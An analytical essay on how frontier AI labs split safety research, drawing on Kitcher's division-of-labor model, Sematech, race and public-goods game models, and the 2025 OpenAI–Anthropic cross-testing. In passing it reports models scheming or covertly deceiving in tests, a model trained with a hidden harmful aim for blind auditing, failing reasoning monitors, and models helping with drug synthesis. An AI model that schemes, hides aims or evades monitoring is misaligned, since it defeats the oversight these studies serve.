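Researchers may also all choose the same method. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. All agree that any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so every chemist uses them. In this case only guesswork would have found the answer, so the chemists are "still working on the problem".

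The chemists' individually sensible choices produced a bad result for the group. In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with n teams succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra teams help. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work, so the chances for the two methods can be added.

Suppose there are ten teams, k is 0.4, and p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for guesswork. If all ten teams use X-rays, they have a 49 percent chance of finding the structure. If six use X-rays and four guess, the chance is 69 percent, the highest for any split.

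Kitcher suggests that selfish chemists might come closer to this than high-minded ones. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and every team using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all ten teams use X-rays, each has about a 5 percent chance of winning. The first team to switch to guesswork would raise its chance to 10 percent, so one does, and others follow until seven teams use X-rays and three guess. The chance that some team finds the structure is then 68 percent, almost as high as it can be.

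This can fail if a method needs many people before it makes any progress, because a lone chemist who switches to it achieves too little. Kitcher's solution is to have the head of a laboratory move a whole group at once. Frontier labs can do this easily, since a manager can assign a whole team to an unpopular approach.

But the prize in the example is worth the same whichever method wins it, whereas labs gain more from safety methods that also improve their products. If winning with X-rays were worth three times as much as winning with guesswork, no team would switch from X-rays, and the chance of success would stay at 49 percent. The incentive that spreads the chemists across methods could therefore lead AI labs to pursue the same ones.

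Crowding would be especially risky if the popular method stopped working. If every lab relied on monitoring models' written reasoning, for example, they would all lose much of their protection at once if it failed. OpenAI finds this kind of monitoring less and less reliable.

Kitcher admits that real scientists do not know their chances this precisely. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) offers an alternative model, which treats research approaches as points in a landscape that scientists explore. Weisberg and Muldoon found that in many fields a mixture of mavericks, who avoid what others have tried, and followers, who build on it, works best. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) adds that a good division of work depends on institutions as well as individual incentives.

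### What the Sematech consortium did to research spending

The US chip industry tried to reduce duplication by doing some research jointly. Fourteen competing companies formed a consortium called Sematech in 1987 to improve how they made chips. The Defense Department paid almost half of the consortium's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Members contributed 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and lent Sematech more than half of its technical staff.

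Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two ways Sematech might have changed its members' research spending. On the *sharing* hypothesis, members had been repeating one another's work, so joining should reduce their total spending. If ten companies each spend $10 million testing the same machine, a consortium can test it once and save them $90 million without losing any knowledge. On the *commitment* hypothesis, members had been neglecting research that would also help their rivals, and joining obliged them to pay for it, which should increase their total spending.

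Irwin and Klenow compared Sematech members with other companies, using data on 71 firms between 1970 and 1993. Membership lowered research spending by roughly 1.4 percent of sales. That came to about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending. They concluded that this supported the sharing hypothesis. When they asked the members directly, only five replied. Two said Sematech had allowed them to spend less, and three said it had made no difference to their total.

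In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) found serious problems with this study. Only six of the 71 firms were Sematech members, and 12 were not directly involved in making or designing chips. When Flamm and Wang reran one calculation on the original data, a reported fall of 1.04 percentage points shrank to 0.01, although another estimated fall of 1.53 points held up. They added more firms and five more years of data, but the results remained very uncertain. They cautiously concluded that Sematech seemed to have reduced its members' spending somewhat.

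They also denied that lower spending shows what kind of research the members shared. Sharing can increase spending. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of preliminary research before a $50 million project that would earn $100 million. Neither will start alone, because it would spend $110 million to earn $100 million. If they split the preliminary research, each pays $80 million in total, so both go ahead, and joint spending rises from nothing to $160 million. But an agreement to fund research that helps rivals can reduce spending if the benefit to rivals is small.

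Sematech's members kept paying for it after the government subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before, which is better evidence that it was useful. But the research helped them make chips more cheaply, so they had a commercial reason to keep paying that may not exist for research on AI catastrophes.

If AI labs founded a similar consortium and then cut their own safety budgets, outsiders would need to know which projects had ended to judge whether the cuts were good news. The labs might have stopped repeating one another's work, or they might have dropped useful parallel approaches and left the consortium to pursue a single idea.

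### What the labs study

There is some evidence about which safety topics the labs cover. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed the relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted 61 papers by approach and identified three topics that might progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities supported them:

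- *Model organisms of misalignment*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it.
- *Multi-agent safety*, which concerns the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.
- *Safety by design*, which means building systems to be safe from the start instead of correcting them afterwards.

Like Finke's count, this one is a crude measure of the labs' work. Stein-Perlman (2024) notes this weakness of counting papers in *IAPS*, a forum post about the survey. One researcher who looked up a field they knew in the survey's data commented under the post that the data were probably fairly noisy.

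The survey is also more than two years old, and at least one of the gaps has since narrowed. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden harmful aim and asked teams that did not know the aim to investigate the model. It was a model organism, and the exercise was also practice in independent checking.

Another gap may be in research on models already in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that Delaney and colleagues covered only work done before a model's release. Researchers outside the labs could study what happens after release, but they need data that the companies hold. Without better access, they have to rely on partnerships with them.

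### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The clearest example of deliberate repetition came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

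No model did best at everything:

- The Claude models were slightly better than OpenAI's o3, and clearly better than its other models, at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.
- They were generally worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safety training.
- On difficult factual questions, they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.
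- In tests for scheming, or covertly deceptive behaviour, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

Anthropic found that none of the models it tested were seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic judged o3 the most robust, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

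Much of what Anthropic found confirmed what OpenAI already knew from its own tests, which had also shown that o3 and similar models did well. The weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on. But Anthropic also tested situations that OpenAI had not given priority, including some about whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour.

OpenAI's evaluation of Claude was only a partly independent check. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude the same prompts that people had used to cause trouble for particular OpenAI models. Claude did well, but it may have weaknesses that those prompts were not designed to find. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned against drawing sweeping conclusions. It also had to allow for mistakes by the automatic grader, which in one case had made Claude look worse than o3 when the two were about equal.

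OpenAI suggested that more standardised tools would make such exercises easier to repeat. According to its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic has since released one such tool, Petri, which uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Shared tools save labs from building the same thing several times, but if every lab relied on Petri alone, they would all miss the same problems. Labs could share the software and still write their own test situations.

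One lab could create some variety by funding several teams with different approaches and keeping them from seeing one another's results, much as Anthropic did with its hidden-aim model. But those teams would still work for managers who share a view of which risks matter, and the company would still gain from a reassuring answer. A second lab or an outside organisation is a better check against both problems. METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and made recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments with its open-weight model gpt-oss.

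The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (2026) reported that the two companies had nearly reached a new testing agreement. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Neither report shows that the companies have repeated the 2025 exercise. Such cooperation may also have to comply with antitrust law.

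### Overlap or gaps

Nobody outside the labs can measure how much of each other's work the labs unknowingly repeat. Reviews such as *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* help researchers see who is working on what, but they cannot list projects that a lab keeps secret. Labs probably repeat failures more often than successes, because a lab that tries a method and abandons it has little reason to publish the result. A rival may then spend months discovering that the same method does not work.

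The evidence of gaps is stronger, though far from complete. Delaney and colleagues named whole topics that the labs were neglecting, and the labs employ few safety researchers compared with their total staff. When researchers are scarce, an unnecessary project also leaves other work undone.

As a rough comparison using the earlier figures, suppose three teams are working on one problem, each with a different approach and a 30 percent chance of success, and nobody is working on a second, equally hard problem. The third team adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of solving the first problem, but would add 30 to the chance of solving the second. It should therefore move unless solving the first problem is at least twice as valuable. If it is repeating another team's approach, it adds nothing and should move even if the second problem is much less important.

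If each test independently misses 20 percent of a model's flaws, a second test reduces the share missed by 16 percentage points, and a third by only about 3. A lab with one spare tester would therefore usually do more good by testing a model that only its developer has tested than one that two labs have already tested.

Al-Ghazzali's principle that neglected duties come first therefore still holds, except for problems so important or uncertain that they justify several attempts. Labs can apply this principle only if they know what their rivals are trying and what has already failed. Secrecy hides both repeated work and gaps, so a lab could leave a crowded problem for one that looks neglected and find that two rivals had done the same.

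## What a lab owes when its rivals do less than their share

Sometimes a lab knows that research is undone because a rival has not done its part. Suppose five labs agree to divide 100 units of safety research equally, and two then do nothing. The other three finish their 20 units each, which leaves 40 undone. If those three do the remaining 40 too, they are taking up the slack, which means doing more than one's fair share because others have not done theirs.

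In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy argues that people don't have to do more when others do less than their share. He sees helping people as a shared project in which each person owes only what they would owe if everyone did their part. Karnein (2014) and Stemplowska (2016) reply that people in danger keep their claim to help even after someone else has failed them. All three write about people's duties to one another, not about AI companies.

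### Two rescuers and two drowning people

Two people are drowning, and two strong swimmers are on the beach. Each rescue would take a swimmer ten minutes and ruin a set of clothes. The swimmers could save one person each, but one swimmer walks away.

Under Murphy's limit, the swimmer who stays owes only one rescue. After that, the swimmer may let the second person drown, even if saving them would be no harder than saving the first. This is very hard to accept, because the second person has done nothing to lose their claim to be rescued, and before the first rescue nothing determines which of the two has no claim on the remaining swimmer.

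The swimmer who makes both rescues can still complain of unfair treatment by the person who left, who might owe them a new set of clothes. But that unfairness gives the swimmer no reason to abandon somebody in the water.

Most people would say the second rescue is not required if it would probably kill the rescuer. This has little to do with fairness, because the same would be true if nobody else had been on the beach to help.

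Murphy's limit is more plausible when the problem never ends. Suppose the other swimmer walks away every day for years, and the one who stays has to give up a job to keep watch. At some point it seems reasonable to say that the one who stays has done enough. Safety research resembles this case more than a single rescue, since a lab that does its rivals' share this year may have to do so again next year.

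Even so, Murphy's limit applies only to duties to help. A lab also has a duty not to endanger people with its own models, and that duty does not shrink because a rival is careless. The limit also works badly if research must reach a threshold before it prevents any harm. If 100 units of research are needed and the three labs stop at 60, their work prevents nothing.

Karnein and Stemplowska therefore seem right about the people at risk. If the three labs can bear the burden of doing the other 40 units, each owes about 13 more, and all three have a complaint against the two that did nothing. However, a lab that does extra safety research may fall behind a rival that refused to help, whereas a swimmer who makes a second rescue does not make the one who left any stronger.

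### The labs' argument against acting alone

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower development, arguing that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. Staff at other labs made similar appeals. Pachocki wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Yet most of these appeals were for everyone to slow down together. Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought no company could credibly slow down alone without the risk of losing ground to less cautious rivals.

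The argument has three premises:

1. *A lab that holds back, or spends heavily on safety, loses its lead.*
2. *A less careful rival takes the lead.*
3. *The harm from having a less careful leader is greater than the good the sacrifice does.*

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a version of the argument that a lab makes the world less safe by sacrificing alone. It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer study how to make AI safe.

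Whether the first premise is true depends on the size of the sacrifice. A lab that paused for a year would probably lose its lead, but one that added a few research teams might not.

The second premise cannot be true of every lab, because if the least careful lab slows down, the lead can only pass to a more careful one. Labs will disagree about which lab is the least careful, and each has a commercial reason to think it is one of the careful ones. American labs also worry about Chinese competitors, so they may accept the premise even if they trust one another.

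The third premise requires comparing the overall risk of disaster with and without extra safeguards. Suppose a careful lab has a 60 percent chance of leading, and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it does. If its rival leads, the chance of disaster is 20 percent. The overall risk is then 14 percent. Now suppose the careful lab adopts expensive safeguards that halve its own risk to 5 percent but slow it down. If its chance of leading falls to 50 percent, the overall risk falls to 12.5 percent. If its chance of leading falls to 30 percent, the overall risk rises to 15.5 percent. The safeguards reduce the overall risk as long as the lab keeps more than a 40 percent chance of leading.

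Published research changes the comparison because it can make the rival safer too. If the rival uses the careful lab's findings to cut its own risk from 20 to 16 percent, the overall risk is 12.7 percent even when the careful lab has only a 30 percent chance of leading. The argument for keeping the lead is therefore much stronger against a unilateral pause than against doing extra research and sharing it. It also does not justify skipping safety research altogether, since one reason to keep the lead is to do that research.

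A lab might also get its rivals to do more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt published safety methods and copy responsible practices to attract staff. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This account comes from Anthropic's chief executive, who has an interest in the strategy's success. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

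### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made parts of their safety policies depend on what other developers do. These clauses mostly concern safety practice, not research, but they are the clearest evidence of what labs think they owe when others do less.

OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 that allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

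Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is less specific. It recommends its measures to the whole industry, and warns that whether Google adopts them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

Anthropic later moved in this direction. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. A footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped the general promise to hold models back. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments had stopped making sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

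The current version has commitments for particular situations. Most of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate AI research or make AI progress twice as fast.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
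| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safety measures | No specific commitment |

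The last row is the case in which a rival does less than its share. Anthropic has not promised to pause in situations the commitments do not cover. It says it would strongly consider doing so, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

The three policies give rivals different incentives. Under OpenAI's clause, a careless competitor can cause OpenAI to lower its safeguards, though they must stay above the competitor's own. Anthropic's second commitment lets careful competitors oblige Anthropic to do more. If every lab made only this second kind of promise, none would have to act first, so all of them could keep their promises and do nothing, as in Schwenkenbecher's example of two funders.

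These clauses may soon apply. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) cites a document from the previous day which says that Anthropic's newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic's policy uses the same threshold to define a highly capable model. Whether Anthropic must delay its next one therefore depends largely on what its competitors are about to build, which it cannot easily see.

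Later that month Anthropic delayed a release anyway. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the delay would give researchers time to develop new protections, and that Amodei might extend it in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. So a lab that doubts the value of acting alone still thought a short delay worthwhile, though this does not show whether it would accept a much longer one.

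### Whether one lab's effort encourages the others

Labs, like many people, make their effort depend on what others do. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr put Swiss students in groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens. A token was worth 1 to a student who kept it, or 0.4 to every member of the group if the student contributed it. Each student therefore earned the most by keeping everything, whatever the others did. The students stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others.

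About half of the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30 percent gave nothing, whatever others gave. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) reviewed 17 replications and found that conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern and that about a fifth of participants were free-riders.

Many conditional cooperators give slightly less than others do, and this can gradually destroy cooperation. Suppose five labs each start with 20 units of research a year, and each then does 90 percent of what the other four averaged in the previous year. After ten years, each does about 7 units a year, although none of them set out to free-ride.

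If one of the five labs keeps doing 20 units whatever the others do, the other four settle at about 14 each instead of declining towards zero. But if those four are free-riders, they do nothing in either case. A lab that takes up the slack may therefore add far more research than its own, or only its own, depending on whether its rivals follow its example or free-ride. It can find out by going first and watching how they respond.

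The experiments are only a rough guide, because the students were not competing with each other. A lab that does more safety research than its rivals could lose customers to them.

### People and AI models in an idealised race

A game that Domingos and Han used with human players includes this kind of competition. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, describe it and repeat it with AI models as the players. Two companies choose in each round between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earns more in the round itself:

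| | Rival develops safely | Rival develops unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Safe development earns | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe development earns | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that has moved furthest wins a prize of 100, which tied companies split. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

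Even in the most dangerous version of the race, a company can expect to gain a lot by cheating briefly. If two companies develop safely for nine rounds, each earns 9 plus half the prize, or 59. If one of them switches to unsafe development for a single round, it has a 90 percent chance of winning the whole prize and earning 110.4, and a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so its expected earnings are about 99. Safe development can last only if the other company notices the switch and responds before the race ends.

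In a simulation of how strategies spread, when the danger was 10 percent, the most common strategy was to develop unsafely throughout. At 60 percent, it was to start unsafely and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent, it was to start safely and then copy the rival.

The human players did not clearly follow this pattern. Domingos and Han found no clear difference in their planned comparison of the 60 and 90 percent versions. In further analysis, they found that people's later choices were linked to the rival's last move, whether they were ahead or behind, and their own first choice. This suggests that early moves in a race can matter a good deal, although analysis of this kind is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

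Pham and colleagues found no common strategy among the seven AI models they tested. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe development reacted differently to danger and to their rivals, and adding a third, fourth or fifth player had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated what they stood to earn. Rewording the description of the game could also change their choices, even though the game itself stayed the same. The results are therefore poor evidence about how companies behave.

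The game also leaves out the most important danger, which is that an AI catastrophe could harm a careful lab and everyone else as much as the lab that caused it. In the game, only a winner can suffer the setback.

### When restraint can last

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold, but once one passes it, a disaster can happen at any time. A disaster ends both firms' profits, whichever of them causes it.

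Fudenberg and Koh compare *racing*, in which both firms always go at full speed, with *pacing*, in which firms that are level advance together at the speed of safety. They find three possibilities:

- If the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. Either firm would gain by abandoning a joint slowdown.
- If the risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm does best by doing what the other does.
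- If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Even against a rival that always races, a leader gains by slowing down briefly.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a game in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. In this model, the comparison is fair only when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, both firms would be better off slowing down, and each would willingly do so if it could count on the other to do the same.

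Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. Firms that pace move at the speed of safety, so they give up less growth when safety moves faster. Suppose the danger is constant above the threshold, and use values for the profit terms that Fudenberg and Koh use in their own examples (2 for a firm's own capability and 1 for its rival's):

| Speed of safety progress | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
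|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Risk below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 | Above 1.0 |
| 0.9 | Risk below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

Risk is the rate of disaster per unit of time. At a risk of 0.3, racing is the only equilibrium if safety progresses at half the firms' maximum speed, but it is no longer an equilibrium if safety progresses at nine tenths of that speed.

This is a strong reason for somebody to fund safety research, but we can't tell from the model who would, because its firms choose only how fast to develop, and safety progresses at the same speed whatever they do. If a firm could pay to speed it up, its rival would benefit as well, so each might again wait for the other to pay.

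A firm that slows down alone sometimes loses little profit. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races tries pacing until the rival catches up. Its expected profit per unit of starting profit falls from 0.3448 to 0.3396, a loss of about 1.5 percent. A firm that cared only about profit would refuse to pace, but one that recognised even a modest duty to others might accept that loss.

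Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress for six months and the safe pace is half of full speed, the firm can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. At intermediate risk, pacing can therefore last only if rivals can detect a breach soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could speed up detection. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, a step it took alone that could make joint restraint easier.

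In the model, if capabilities start far enough above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

### How rivals respond when one lab slows down

The labs' argument assumes that when one lab slows down, its rivals will carry on or take advantage. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn with a more hopeful conclusion. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

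In the same model, firms may otherwise race even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. When more firms race, each puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety.

Rivals respond less generously in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan models three labs that each put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and the rest into serving customers. They reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field after 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would cut capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6 percent.

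If only one lab cuts its research that far, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. So acting alone is much less effective than acting together, but in this model it still makes the world safer. The model assumes that the labs are equally careful, which leaves out the second premise of the labs' argument. The sacrifice would do harm only if differences in how careful the labs are raised the risk by more than the sacrifice lowers it in the model.

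Rivals may slow down or speed up in response to a small sacrifice. In Gan's model, each lab gets a basic value if it survives, and the winner also gets a prize. With three labs, rivals slow down slightly if the prize is more than three times the basic value and speed up if it is less. With five labs, they slow down only if the prize is more than 15 times the basic value.

Gan also finds that labs partly offset better safety research by going faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old speed. But they would raise their capability research to 61 percent of compute, and the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety progress encourages restraint. The results differ because Gan's racing labs do not tie their speed to safety. They slow down only as far as a delay removes enough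 danger, and better safety research leaves less danger to remove. A lab that makes up for its rivals' missing safety research should therefore expect them to offset part of the benefit, though in this case about three quarters of it would remain.

Gan's formulas can also be used to estimate what taking up the slack would cost a lab. Suppose each of the three labs ought to move another 5 percent of its compute from capability research to safety, but only one is willing. If the other two do not change their speed, the costs to that lab are as follows:

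| Compute the lab moves to safety | Delay to its own progress | Chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33% |
| 5% (its own share) | 0.6 months | 32% |
| 15% (all three labs' shares) | 2.1 months | 30% |

The delays are short because a slower lab still benefits from its growing stock of chips. Doing the work of all three labs lowers this lab's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. The sacrifice is real and unfair, but modest. If these figures are roughly right, a leading lab cannot refuse to do its rivals' share of the research on the grounds that it would lose the race.

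The excuse is much better for a lab asked to stop almost all capability research while others continue. It would give up most of its chance of winning for about a quarter of the safety that a common rule would bring. On Aas's account, it would still have to be ready to stop if its rivals did. The estimated delay from extra safety research also includes only the effect of diverting compute. If that research also took the lab's best researchers, the delay could be much longer.

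## Turning a shared duty into assigned duties

If somebody fixed each lab's share of the research in advance and made that share hard to refuse, a lab would less often have to do work its rivals had neglected. The shared duty would then become several duties, each belonging to a named company.

Sometimes choosing a lab is enough to get the work done. In the volunteer's dilemma with five labs, a safety method is worth 100 to each lab and costs 25 to develop. The lab they choose gains 75 by doing the work and nothing by backing out, so nobody has to threaten it.

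But if competition raises the cost to 105, the chosen lab would lose 5 by keeping its word. The method is still worth 500 to the five labs together, so if they split the cost equally, each pays 21 and has a net gain of 79. Each lab would gain more if the others covered its share, so an agreement like this needs a way to check who has paid and a penalty for those who have not.

### Penalties in public-goods experiments

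*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) tested penalties with 112 students, using the same game that showed how common conditional cooperators are. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and each contributed token earned each of the four members 0.4 tokens.

The students played ten rounds of this game as described and ten with an extra step, in which they saw what each of the others had contributed and could give any of them up to ten penalty points. Each point took away 10 percent of what that person had earned in the round. Giving someone one point cost the giver 1 token, two points cost 2, three cost 4, and ten cost 30.

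Suppose three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The fourth earns 44, compared with 32 for contributing like the rest. If each of the other three spends 1 token on one penalty point, the free-rider's earnings fall to 30.8, less than contributing would have earned. But a purely selfish player would not spend the token. In some sessions the computer reshuffled the groups every round, so if punishment led a free-rider to contribute more, the benefit would almost always go to people other than the punisher. If all the players were selfish and knew it, nobody would punish and nobody would contribute.

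The students did punish, and contributions rose sharply:

| Average contribution out of 20 | All rounds, no penalties | All rounds, penalties | Last round, no penalties | Last round, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Groups that stayed together | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In groups that stayed together, 53 percent of students gave nothing in the last round without penalties. With penalties, every student gave something, and 82.5 percent gave everything they had. The penalties fell mainly on students who gave much less than the others. A student in one of these groups who gave at least 14 tokens less than the other three members' average received 6.8 penalty points on average and lost about two thirds of that round's earnings. Most students penalized for holding back gave more in the next round.

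In the opening round, groups with penalties earned roughly 40 percent less than groups without them. Groups that stayed together were ahead from the fourth round, but reshuffled groups took nine rounds to get ahead. By the end, the gain was about 20 percent for groups that stayed together and 10 percent for reshuffled groups. A penalty scheme for AI labs might also look like a failure if its members judged it by the first year.

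Fehr and Gächter think people punished because free-riding made them angry. They described to other students a similar group in which three members gave between 14 and 18 and the fourth gave 2. On average, those students rated their anger at the fourth member at 5.7 out of 7. A lab's managers may get angry with a rival too, but they would have trouble persuading investors to fund punishment that brings no return. Punishing is itself a volunteer's dilemma, since every lab would prefer that another lab paid for it. Labs would probably need a separate body to impose penalties.

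### Where penalties fail

Penalties can fall on people who contribute. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran public-goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only those who gave little, but in others they punished generous people just as much, which sometimes cancelled out all the benefits of punishment. Generous people were punished more in countries where the rule of law was weak and people disapproved less of things like cheating on taxes. Among labs, rivals might accuse a company of exaggerating dangers whenever it published a worrying result.

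Penalties have another weakness when their effect is partly random. In the online experiments reported in *The cost of noise*, participants in this condition punished more but did not cooperate more, because more of the punishment fell on people who had contributed. Labs would face a related problem because their contributions are hard to judge. It is easy to see that a student gave 3 tokens out of 20, but much harder to tell whether a research programme failed because the problem was difficult or because the lab gave it to its weakest team.

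Penalties seem to work well for weakest-link goods, where the smallest contribution decides the outcome. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in southern Europe, where punishment of generous people is common. In the ordinary public goods game, such punishment harmed cooperation, as it usually does. In the weakest-link game, penalties raised contributions substantially, and participants used them less than in the ordinary game.

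This favours using penalties for safety practice, which is closer to a weakest-link good. If one lab leaves out a safeguard, the body can identify the lab and the safeguard. But if one lab could discover a method for everyone, penalising the other four for not discovering it would be pointless. Penalties for not doing research make sense only after somebody has decided which lab should do it.

Penalties also have to be large enough. If a company cares only about money, saves $100 million by skipping its share, and has a 25 percent chance of getting caught, only a penalty of more than $400 million will deter it.

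### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

The US chemical industry adopted a code called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to sign it, but for more than a decade they did not have to let outsiders check whether they followed it, and the association had no real penalty for members that didn't.

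King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with those of other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, controlled more carefully for differences between companies that join and those that do not. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

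The same two economists also found that members had fewer accidents. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If so, a code without penalties may be enough to get labs to do the work that protects them. Research that mainly benefits rivals and the public is more like reducing emissions.

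The usual contrast is with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US electricity companies founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. INPO sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect each plant about every two years and gives the plant a grade. It doesn't publish the grades, but it announces them to the heads of all the companies at a private meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

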